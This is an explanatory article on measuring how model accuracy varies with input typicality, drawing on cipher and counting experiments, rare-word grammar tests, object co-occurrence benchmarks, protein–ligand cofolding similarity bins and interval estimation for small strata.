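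Even there, a correlation doesn't show how much the models differ in accuracy. If every model scored between 70% and 72% on the subset, the ranking could reverse completely without making much difference to patients. MIT EECS also describes models as worst on up to 75% of "patients", but the figure refers to images as a group, and the best model may still read many of them correctly.

The article adds that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart). The paper's introduction makes the same claim, but its analysis compares how common various conditions are inside and outside the selected subset, rather than the models' accuracy on patients who have them. The X-rays are labeled for these conditions, so an evaluator could test the claim directly by treating each condition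 as a stratum and comparing the models on it.

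## Separating typicality from difficulty

A gap between common and rare inputs can be a false alarm. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly and 60% of hard ones, however typical they are of its training data. If 80% of the common questions are easy, compared with 20% of the rare ones, the two strata score:

common questions: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

rare questions: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

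The 21-point gap comes entirely from difficulty, which is a confound here because it varies with typicality. The stratified results would still correctly predict accuracy for users who ask rare questions more often, as long as those questions are as hard as the rare ones in the test. But collecting more training data on rare subjects would not close the gap.

### Comparing inputs of equal difficulty

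If the difficulty of each question is on record, the evaluator can compare common and rare questions of the same difficulty:

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95% | 95% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 60% |
| All, in their actual proportions | 88% | 67% |
| All, weighted half easy and half hard | 77.5% | 77.5% |

In the last row, the pooling formula uses the same weights for both strata, and the gap disappears. The comparison needs enough questions in every cell. If 100 of a test's 1,000 questions are rare, only 20 are both rare and easy, and a score of 95% on those 20 has a standard error of about 5 points.

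When several properties vary at once, the cells soon become too small and a regression is more practical. If p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, the regression might be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × typicality + b₂ × difficulty + b₃ × length

The coefficient b₁ measures how much typicality changes the log-odds of a correct answer among questions of the same difficulty and length. In the example above, it is zero. This version assumes that typicality matters equally for easy and hard questions, which some of the cipher experiments described later contradict. Adding a typicality × difficulty term removes that assumption. Neither method can adjust for unrecorded properties.

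Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, crossed rarity with error for a model that plans a walking route five seconds ahead from street video. They described each episode by the objects in view, the positions of those objects and the walker's movement. A feature a that occurs in DF(a) of the N episodes has this rarity:

IDF(a) = log[(N + 1) / (DF(a) + 1)]

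An episode's score is the sum of its features' rarities divided by the square root of the number of features. The 5% of episodes with the highest scores counted as rare. An episode counted as hard if it was among the worst 3% for either the average distance between the planned and real routes or the distance between their end points. Hard episodes made up 4.92% of the total.

Xia and colleagues report that 24.18% of hard episodes were rare and that 14.48% of rare episodes were hard. These figures don't fit the stated cut-offs, which make the two groups almost the same size, so the two percentages should be almost equal. With either figure, though, the overlap is roughly three to five times what chance would produce, and most hard episodes are common ones.

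The overlap may be partly due to the rarity score, which tends to be higher for busy scenes. Four features with a rarity of 3 each give a score of 6, while 16 features with a rarity of only 2 each give a score of 8. Crowded streets are probably also harder to cross, so the score could reflect difficulty as well as rarity.

Difficulty here means the model's own error, so the overlap can't show whether a rare episode would be hard for a model that had seen many like it. A fine-tuning experiment suggests that more suitable training data can make hard episodes easier. On a fixed set of hard test episodes, the average error was 0.286 metres. Further training on random episodes reduced it to 0.277, training on hard episodes reduced it to 0.230, and training on a mixture of the two reduced it to 0.217, about a quarter below the original error. Difficulty measured this way therefore depends partly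 on training coverage, which makes it risky to adjust for.

### Adjusting away a real effect

Suppose an evaluator has no difficulty ratings and uses another language model instead, calling a question hard if that model gets it wrong. Suppose also that all the questions are equally complex, but the other model has learned 90% of the common answers and only 50% of the rare ones, because the rare ones seldom appear in training text. The tested model learned from similar text, and its results are:

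| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the other model gets right | 95% | 95% |
| Questions the other model gets wrong | 40% | 40% |
| All questions | 89.5% | 67.5% |

Typicality accounts for the whole 22-point gap here, but an evaluator would conclude that it has no effect, because this table has the same pattern as the one for the false alarm. Rarity made the questions hard for both models, so holding "difficulty" fixed removed the effect the evaluator wanted to measure. Statisticians would call difficulty a mediator in this case, because the effect of typicality passes through it.

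An evaluator can't separate the two cases from the scores alone. They have to know why some questions are rated harder, which depends on how the ratings were made. Ratings based on models' errors are the most doubtful, which also limits Salaudeen and colleagues' comparison of their reversed subsets with the most misclassified images. Length in tokens is doubtful too, since tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces. Human error rates are more reliable, but people also struggle with things they have rarely encountered. The most reliable measures come from the structure of the task, such as the number of digits in a multiplication, but few benchmarks record them.

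An evaluator whose only measure of difficulty is doubtful can report the performance gap between typical and atypical inputs with and without adjusting for it. If the two figures differ greatly, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the measure really captures difficulty.

### Ciphers, lists and letter counts

A cleaner solution is to build matched inputs that pose the same task and differ, as far as possible, only in typicality. The best-known examples come from *Embers of Autoregression* by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word would do better when a task, its input or its correct output is probable in internet text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

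One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report a similar comparison for counting the letters in a list. GPT-4's results on these and three other tasks were:

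| Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (ordinary sentence as answer) | 13% (improbable word sequence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence as answer) | 53% (improbable word sequence) |
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (the answer is 30) | 17% (the answer is 29) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
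| Encode a message with a shift of 13 | 21% (probable message) | 11% (improbable message) |

Counting is the most convincing comparison, since a list of 29 letters can hardly be harder to count than a list of 30. It also shows that the score on a typical stratum can overstate a model's ability. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29 letters. The 17% accuracy on lists of 29 reveals that GPT-4 is weak at counting. The 97% accuracy on lists of 30 exaggerates its ability, because a model that tends to answer 30 will score well on those lists whether or not it can count.

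Most typicality scores describe the input, but McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the output affected accuracy more. Enciphered text looks like gibberish whether the hidden message is ordinary or not, so a score computed from the prompt could miss the 38-point accuracy gap between likely and unlikely messages. If a test has reference answers, an evaluator can score their typicality as well.

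Ordinary cipher messages would probably be easier for people too, because someone who has decoded half of an ordinary sentence can often guess the rest, which is impossible with an unrelated string of words. Changing the size of the shift avoids this problem because the hidden sentence can stay the same. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

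McCoy and colleagues chose tasks because they expected models to make errors on them. The accuracy gaps they found show that probability can affect accuracy when the procedure is fixed, but not how much of the gap on an ordinary benchmark comes from typicality.

### Reasoning models

Developers have since trained models to work through many intermediate steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this kind. It did much better than the older models, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

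The older models had done far worse on rare versions of at least some tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions of each task, so how common a task was no longer seemed to affect its scores. But it scored close to 100% on some tasks, which left little room for a gap to appear.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. They had the model sort lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. The model then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, the shift of 13 had no advantage for highly probable messages, but it did for less probable ones. A typicality × difficulty term can detect this interaction. An evaluator who tested only easy items would conclude that typicality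 no longer mattered.

The length of o1-preview's reasoning gave further evidence. The model scored 100% on common acronyms and 99.9% on rare ones, but it used far more tokens on the rare ones. It also used far more on the rarer cipher, but about the same number on both versions in the other three pairs of tasks. When accuracy is near its ceiling, token counts can still show that one stratum takes more work.

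Later tests are narrower. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares the shift cipher with Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. It describes the two ciphers as similar in design but the shift cipher as more common in pretraining text. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a stricter design for two small open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. The text to decode is a string of random letters, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible and any consistent preference must come from the model.

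Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full set of tests on the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably get the maximum score on many of the original tasks, so a useful repeat would need to use harder versions or compare token counts.

### Rare words in the same grammar

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) matches inputs on grammar and varies the words. It starts from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences, so it doesn't by itself make the model wrong.

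White and Arase regenerated all 67 of BLiMP's sentence types with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, making 1,000 pairs for each type in each band. The median word in the common band was about 160 times as frequent as the one in the rarest band. They tested seven base models (those without instruction tuning) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

As expected, every model found sentences less probable as the words became rarer, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the rarest bands. The larger Gemma and Qwen models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, while the larger Llama lost less, so size had no consistent effect. An evaluator who measured performance by perplexity would have reported a severe problem with rare words, even though the models' grammatical choices hardly changed.

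The small average conceals large changes in both directions. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was grammatical and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives the average accuracy of six base models on common words and the change, in points, for the rarest words:

| Sentence type | Probability of the sentence | Asking yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Passive ("Andrea isn't avoided by Irene") | 79.9%, −14.1 | 91.4%, −15.1 |
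| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 65.3%, −9.9 | 90.5%, −17.9 |
| Verbs that can drop their object | 66.6%, −1.6 | 87.0%, −14.4 |
| Gender of "himself" or "herself" | 97.4%, −7.5 | 97.9%, −8.5 |
| Verb agreement despite a distracting clause | 65.5%, +9.1 | 82.3%, +5.0 |

White and Arase attribute the pattern to what the model needs to know about each individual word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, because "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" normally can't. Someone who has rarely seen "flounce" can't work this out from its form. Agreement between a plural noun and its verb usually shows in the endings, so the rule carries over to unfamiliar words. Kandpal and colleagues' results on entity counts fit the same explanation, since facts about people also have to be learned separately for each person.

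The improvements on agreement have a different cause. Common words can introduce distractions, such as "bags" in "the man bags", which could be a noun or a verb. Replacing common words with rare ones removed some of these distractions, so the two bands differed in difficulty for reasons other than rarity. The measured loss also depends on the test method. On verbs that can drop their object, it was 1.6 points by one method and 14.4 by the other, probably because accuracy under the first method was already low.

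### Did the sentences get harder for people?

White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 of the pairs, from 12 sentence types. On the eight types selected because models did worse with rarer words, the speakers did worse too. When they made a choice, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share of "cannot decide" responses rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and not knowing a word became a more common reason for them. On the three types selected because models were stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed close to 98%.

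The team then kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence. This reduced the models' decline on the eight types from 6.7 points to 4.2. Over a third of the apparent effect therefore came from pairs that people also found doubtful.

Neither figure is necessarily the true effect of rarity. Dropping a generated sentence removes an error in the test if the sentence is ambiguous, but it removes the kind of case the benchmark was meant to contain if the sentence is sound and people rejected it because they didn't know "flounce". White and Arase call their human study a check on the quality of the sentences rather than an estimate of how rarity affects people, partly because the sentences in different bands were separate samples.

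They also tested whether sentence length or unusual word combinations could explain the decline. It persisted when they matched sentences on length in each model's tokens. To measure how familiar the combinations were, they looked up local pairs, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there rose from 17.7% in the common band to 86.3% in the rarest. But within a sentence type and band, accuracy was only 2.2 points higher in the quarter of items with the most familiar combinations than in the quarter with the least familiar.

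Rewriting a benchmark can change the scores. Six of the seven base models did worse on the regenerated common sentences than on the original BLiMP, although both use mostly common words. The median drop was 1.6 points, about as large as the average effect of rarity. Comparing the original benchmark with a new set of rare sentences would have mixed the effect of rewriting with the effect of rarity, so it is safer to generate both the common and the rare sentences with the same procedure.

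### Objects in unusual company

In images, an object can be common and its surroundings rare. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured whether recognition models do worse when an object appears beside things that seldom accompany it. They scored pairs of object types by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

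Here p(a) is the share of training images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of images and microwaves in 2%. If they were independent, 0.02% of images would contain both. If the real share is 0.1%, five times as high, then:

NPMI = log 5 / −log 0.001 = 1.61 / 6.91 = 0.23

Suppose cars appear in 10% of images, and 0.1% of images would contain both a car and a toaster if the two were independent, but only 0.01% do. The score is then −2.30 / 9.21, or −0.25. Independent objects score 0, objects that always appear together score 1, and the score approaches −1 for objects that never appear together. Dividing by −log p(a, b) makes scores for common and rare objects easier to compare than raw counts, which are high for most pairs that include people because people appear alongside almost everything.

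Gairola and colleagues computed NPMI on about 117,000 training photos from COCO. For each object, they ranked its possible companions by NPMI and treated the top fifth as typical and the bottom fifth as atypical. The typical test set for dogs contains photos with a dog and at least one typical companion but no atypical one, and the atypical set is the reverse. Both sets contain dogs, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether dogs are easier to recognise than toasters.

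All five families of model did worse on the atypical photos, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. These are some of the gaps:

| Model | What it does | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, larger version | Finds objects from a fixed list | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Finds objects named in a text prompt | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a linear classifier | Names the objects in an image | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Finds objects from a fixed list | 9.5 |
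| CLIP | Matches images with text | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Matches images with text | 11.0 |

The models use different scoring measures, so the gaps are comparable only within a family. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and OpenCLIP on about two billion, yet OpenCLIP has the wider gap. The larger Co-DINO has a narrower gap than the smaller one. Gairola and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't close the gap and that a larger model narrows it without closing it. One plausible reason more data doesn't close it is that a bigger collection of web images contains the same objects in much the same combinations. But CLIP's and OpenCLIP's data also came from different sources, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

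### Synthetic scenes

Real photos that show an object with unusual companions may also differ from typical photos in other ways. A dog beside a spoon is probably indoors, perhaps partly behind a table, while a dog beside a frisbee is probably on open grass. To control for this, Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 synthetic scenes in which an object appears with up to five typical or atypical companions. Some scenes pair objects that never occur together in the COCO training photos.

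A program chose the objects, planned a layout and wrote a caption, and an image generator made the scene from these. Other models then marked the objects in each scene and rejected scenes with missing or unwanted objects. 44.6% of the scenes passed. If the checking models also fail on unusual combinations, they will have rejected some of the hardest atypical scenes, which would make the measured gap too small.

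The results for a DINOv3 classifier fine-tuned on COCO show what this control adds. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed objects and false detections:

| Companions in the scene | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the background varies) | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

The classifier barely loses accuracy on scenes with four typical companions, even though they are as crowded as scenes with four atypical ones, so crowding alone can't explain the decline. The decline was much smaller in other models. The smaller Co-DINO's accuracy gap between typical and atypical companions levelled off at about 8 points. The gaps for LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images, were smaller and didn't grow with the number of companions.

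The image generator might also draw unusual scenes badly, since it learned from real images too. Gairola and colleagues therefore asked people to list every object they could identify in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 scenes that added objects never found with it in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% of the single-object scenes and 97.3% of the scenes with added objects, while the fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The main object was clearly visible, so bad drawing can't account for much of the drop. The test used an earlier version of the benchmark with fewer quality checks, which if anything strengthens the result.

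### Changing the company in training

Gairola and colleagues also pasted objects into the training images, which breaks up the usual combinations. For the fine-tuned DINOv3, an existing pasting method reduced the average gap on the synthetic scenes from 22.2 points to −0.7, and a version that favoured unlikely combinations reduced it to −0.8. The classifier's dependence on familiar combinations in these scenes therefore came largely from its training images rather than its design.

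On real photos, the version that favoured unlikely companions reduced the gap only from 5.5 points to 3.9. Training on pasted objects may help a model less with real photos than with synthetic ones. Or much of the remaining gap may come from differences in size, lighting and position between the two sets of photos, which the synthetic scenes had removed.

A test on a second collection, Objects365, gives some support to the latter explanation. Gairola and colleagues split its photos in two ways, by NPMI in COCO and by NPMI in Objects365 itself. Both models had been fine-tuned on COCO, so if the gap arose because objects rarely appeared together in training, it should be larger for the COCO split. For DINOv3 it was, at 13.8 points against 7.9 for the Objects365 split. For the smaller Co-DINO, the COCO split showed the smaller gap, at 2.4 points against 4.6. Part of Co-DINO's gap may therefore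 reflect which photos are hard, although both models started from weights trained on other images, so COCO doesn't cover all their training data.

### Setting the frequency in training

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, held difficulty constant by inserting the same task into pretraining at different frequencies. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on the public corpus Dolma, adding two artificial tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order. The other was to add them in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock.

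Each example consisted of two symbols and an answer, with the symbols drawn from 100 randomly chosen tokens. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing, so a model couldn't pass the test by memorising the training examples alone. At the lowest frequency, training included about one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 over a full run of about 50,000 batches.

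Larger models learned the rare tasks much better than smaller ones. On modular addition, only larger models trained with the more frequent examples generalised to the test half. Because the task and the test examples stay the same across frequencies, any difference between two models of the same size must come from how often the task appeared in training, apart from chance variation between training runs.

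How examples were spaced also mattered. Huang and colleagues inserted one example in every batch, or ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. The total frequency was the same each time, but the model had a higher loss on the task when the gaps were long. Two facts that appear equally often in a corpus may therefore not be equally likely to be learned, even though they would get the same frequency score.

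### Why size helps with rare tasks

Huang and colleagues explain the advantage of larger models with a simplified network that learns several regression tasks and has room for N features. Each task has a series of features, and each feature j has a strength λⱼ, the amount by which learning it reduces the error on that task. If the task makes up a share π of the training data, the feature's value to the network is:

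utility = π × λⱼ

They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, with strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9 for the first three features of each:

| Feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| Next | 0.213 | 0.038 |
| Next | 0.094 | 0.017 |

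A network that can represent only two features uses both for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network that can represent three also learns the rare task's strongest feature. The value of a complex task is spread over many weak features, so a network learns it only if the task is common or the network is large. Rarity and difficulty therefore hurt performance in combination, since a small network may still learn a rare task if it is simple, or a complex one if it is common.

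The OLMo models showed a related pattern during training. Updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost independent of it in the billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues argue that small models keep overwriting what they learned from a rare example before the next one arrives, while large models retain it.

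This seems to conflict with FreqBLiMP, where larger models weren't consistently better with rare words. But FreqBLiMP compared models with at least several billion parameters on words that probably appeared many times in their training data, while most of the OLMo models were far smaller. Huang and colleagues didn't test larger models or models trained for much longer. In the OLMo experiment, they varied only frequency because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

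### Evidence about cause

The designs differ in what they hold fixed, and so in which explanations they leave open:

| Design | Held fixed | Other possible explanations for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tabulation or regression | Recorded properties, such as difficulty and length | Anything unrecorded |
| Real photos of the same object in different company | The object to recognise | Size, position and lighting |
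| Constructed inputs, such as ciphers or synthetic scenes | The task, and much of its form | Side effects of construction, such as guessable messages or ambiguous sentences |
| Different training data, same test | The test inputs | Side effects of the change in training, and chance differences between runs |

Only the last design changes what the model has seen while keeping the test the same. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this with leaked paraphrases, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did it by removing dolphin pictures. Constructed inputs vary how common something is in the world or in a public corpus, which only roughly matches how often it appears in training. White and Arase, for example, took their word frequencies from a general resource rather than from any model's training data.

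Stronger evidence about cause often comes from less natural cases. Huang and colleagues can attribute a difference to frequency with some confidence, but users don't need a language model to compare random symbols. Cross-tabulation covers the questions users ask, but it provides the weakest evidence about cause. The study by Gairola and colleagues is useful partly because it combines real photos, synthetic scenes and a change in training, and the size of the effect varies so much between them.

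Few evaluators can retrain a large model, but most can write a few hundred matched pairs of questions for the stratum with the largest gap. Suppose rare questions score 20 points lower than common ones on the full benchmark, while pairs that differ only in whether a name is common or rare show a gap of 4 points. The name's rarity then probably explains only a small part of the 20 points, and the evaluator should look for other differences between the questions, such as the number of reasoning steps. But if the pairs are so easy that the model scores close to 100%, the small gap is weak evidence, and the evaluator needs harder pairs before ruling out typicality.

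## Cutting scores into strata and estimating accuracy in each

Each test input has its own typicality score, but accuracy is measured over a group of inputs. The evaluator therefore has to divide the scores into ranges and measure accuracy in each, or fit a curve that relates accuracy to the score. Narrow ranges group inputs with similar scores, but each range contains few inputs, so its accuracy estimate is uncertain.

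### Runs N' Poses

Runs N' Poses, a benchmark from structural biology, is a good worked example because its similarity bins and their sizes are public. Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. Cofolding models predict the protein's structure and the ligand's position together. They are trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models (AlphaFold3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) on 2,600 protein–ligand systems released in the archive after the models' training cutoff of 30 September 2021.

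A late release date doesn't make a system new. As Walters notes in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, crystallographers often deposit structures that are similar or even identical to earlier ones. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore scored each system against its closest match in the training data:

similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap

Pocket coverage is the percentage of the protein's residues (its building blocks) around the ligand that line up with those around the ligand in the training structure. Ligand overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two ligands match in shape and chemical features. A system with 90% pocket coverage and a ligand overlap of 0.8 scores 90 × 0.8 = 72.

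Each model made 25 predictions per system, and the team judged the one that the model ranked highest. That prediction counted as a success if the ligand's root-mean-square distance from its measured position was less than 2 ångströms and a second score, based on the distances between ligand and protein, exceeded 0.8. The main comparison covers only the 2,077 systems that all four models could process, so its results don't apply to the remaining fifth of the benchmark.

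All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. Škrinjar and colleagues graph the success rate in each bin but don't tabulate the values. Walters describes the decline as almost linear, and IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* puts success at about 20% for the most novel ligand poses. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives exact figures for the least similar bin (scores from 0 to 20). On 90 ligands from 83 systems, AlphaFold3 succeeded on 28.9% and Protenix on 21.1%.

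The team also checked whether the least similar systems were harder. They gave the true protein structure and the location of the pocket to Glide, a conventional docking program that places ligands by physics-based scoring. Glide did about equally well in every bin, so difficulty in placing the ligand doesn't explain the decline. The check doesn't cover difficulty in predicting the protein's shape, since Glide didn't have to predict it.

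A public review of the preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025) raised a different problem. AlphaFold3's developers chose between versions of their model using structures from after September 2021, so some of the test systems may have influenced that choice. This could have raised AlphaFold3's scores slightly.

### Where to cut

Some ligands, such as common cofactors, occur in many unrelated proteins. A system can score low on similarity even though its ligand has over 100 close analogues in the training data, and Škrinjar and colleagues found that most successes in the low bins came from ligands like these. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* (2025), a version of the benchmark on a public hosting site, leaves them out. Its 2,073 systems fall into eight bins:

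| Similarity to training data | Systems | Share of test | 95% margin of error at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 | 3.7% | ±11.0 points |
| 20–30 | 106 | 5.1% | ±9.4 |
| 30–40 | 149 | 7.2% | ±7.9 |
| 40–50 | 272 | 13.1% | ±5.9 |
| 50–60 | 301 | 14.5% | ±5.6 |
| 60–70 | 364 | 17.6% | ±5.1 |
| 70–80 | 328 | 15.8% | ±5.4 |
| 80–100 | 477 | 23.0% | ±4.5 |

These cut-offs are fixed, and they make the accuracy estimate least precise in the least similar bin. The alternative is to give every bin the same number of inputs. Eight equal bins would hold about 259 systems each, with a margin of about 6 points. But the lowest bin would contain all 182 systems that score below 30 and 77 that score between 30 and 40. For systems in the 30 to 40 range, the closest training match shares over 80% of the pocket on average, so the bin would mix novel systems with fairly familiar ones.

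Fixed cut-offs also mean the same thing across tests. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark for the same task, 87% of the complexes score above 50. If both tests were split into eight bins with equal numbers of complexes, the second-lowest bin would lie almost entirely above 50 in PoseBusters but between 30 and 50 in Runs N' Poses. Equal-sized bins make more sense for a score without natural units, such as kernel density, where only the order of the inputs matters.

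A fixed cut-off is useful only if the underlying score measures similarity well. Developers of cofolding models have commonly treated a protein as new if its sequence is less than 40% identical to any in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this misses many proteins of the same family with the same pocket, which would put near-copies of training examples in the "novel" stratum. Their own score can also group unlike cases. A familiar ligand pose in a new pocket (0.9 × 20%) and a new pose in a familiar pocket (0.2 × 90%) both score 18 and so share a bin, although a model might handle one much better than the other.

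Even with fixed cut-offs, the inputs in each bin change when the training data change. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on structures released up to June 2023, so Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated every similarity for it. The extra data moved test systems into higher-similarity bins, but the model didn't seem to do better on unfamiliar systems. Its pooled average could therefore rise without any improvement within a bin, because familiar systems now had more weight in the pooling formula. As the archive becomes more varied, the low-similarity bins lose systems, so the most informative strata get harder to fill each year.

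### How many bins

One possible rule sets the number of bins B from the size n of the rarer class:

B = max(4, min(8, floor(n/8)))

The rarer class is whichever outcome occurs less often. In a test of 1,000 pairs of molecules of which 40 bind, n is 40. The rule divides n by 8, rounds down, and then keeps the result between 4 and 8:

| n | n/8, rounded down | Bins | Rarer class per bin, on average |
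|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 12.5 |

Counting the rarer class makes sense because a bin with 200 negatives and no positives has no AUC. But the rule controls only the average count per bin. If most of the 40 binding pairs are typical of the training data, the atypical bins may still have only one or two each.

Eight cases per bin are also far too few to report an accuracy for each bin separately. If a model gets half of eight cases right, the standard error is 18 percentage points. The rule suits an evaluator who will fit a curve through the bins, because the curve averages out some of the noise.

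If readers will compare results bin by bin, it is better to choose the number of bins based on the precision needed. At an accuracy near 50%, a margin of error of 10 points takes about 96 inputs per bin, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. A test with 1,000 inputs can therefore support ten equal bins with a 10-point margin, but only two with a 5-point margin.

A curve fitted to the individual inputs needs no cut-offs. The simplest is the previous section's regression for the log-odds of success, with similarity as the only predictor. Every input helps to estimate the slope b₁, and two systems that score 29 and 31 get nearly the same prediction instead of falling in different bins. However, the regression assumes a shape for the curve, and this assumption matters most where data are scarce. In the Polaris version, 71% of the systems score above 50 and under 4% score below 20, so the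 fitted value at a score of 10 depends mainly on results at much higher scores. If accuracy is steady down to a score of 30 and then drops sharply, the curve will smooth out the drop. Plotting the bin results on top of the curve shows such a misfit.

### Error bars in small strata

The usual error bar for an accuracy p on n inputs relies on the normal approximation:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This works badly in small strata, especially when accuracy is high or low. The previous section's example had 20 rare but easy questions. If the model gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the model is certainly perfect. But a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, so its nominal 95% interval would miss the true accuracy in more than a third of tests.

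Bootstrap intervals have the same problem. The bootstrap draws many samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled accuracies as the interval. If all 20 observed answers are correct, every resample has an accuracy of 100%, so the interval again has no width.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy under which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, this works out to:

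centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For a success rate of 20% on the 76 least similar systems in Runs N' Poses, it runs from about 13% to 30%. The normal approximation would give 11% to 29%, so with 76 systems the choice of formula affects the interval much less than the number of systems does.

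The Wilson intervals for the published results on 90 ligands are 21% to 39% for AlphaFold3 and 14% to 31% for Protenix. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* also gives the average success rate over all 25 predictions per ligand, which is 25.6 ± 1.6% for AlphaFold3. The much smaller ±1.6% is the standard deviation between repeated predictions for the same 90 ligands. It measures the randomness in the model's sampling but leaves out the uncertainty from having only 90 ligands, which is the uncertainty that matters for predicting success on other unfamiliar ligands.

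### Differences between strata

The uncertainty in a gap combines the uncertainties of both strata. A standard method, due to Newcombe, builds the interval for a difference from the two Wilson intervals. The table applies it to the least similar bin, with 20% success on 76 systems, and to invented success rates for two other bins:

| Compared with | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in the next bin (106 systems) | 10 points | −3 to 22 |
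| 35% in the next bin (106 systems) | 15 points | 2 to 27 |
| 85% in the most similar bin (477 systems) | 65 points | 54 to 73 |

A benchmark of this size can therefore show a large decline in accuracy from one end of the scale to the other, but it gives little evidence about the change between neighbouring bins. To tell whether accuracy drops suddenly below a similarity of 20, an evaluator would need several times as many systems there.

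The middle row also shows why readers shouldn't judge a gap by whether two error bars overlap. The separate intervals, 13% to 30% and 27% to 44%, overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

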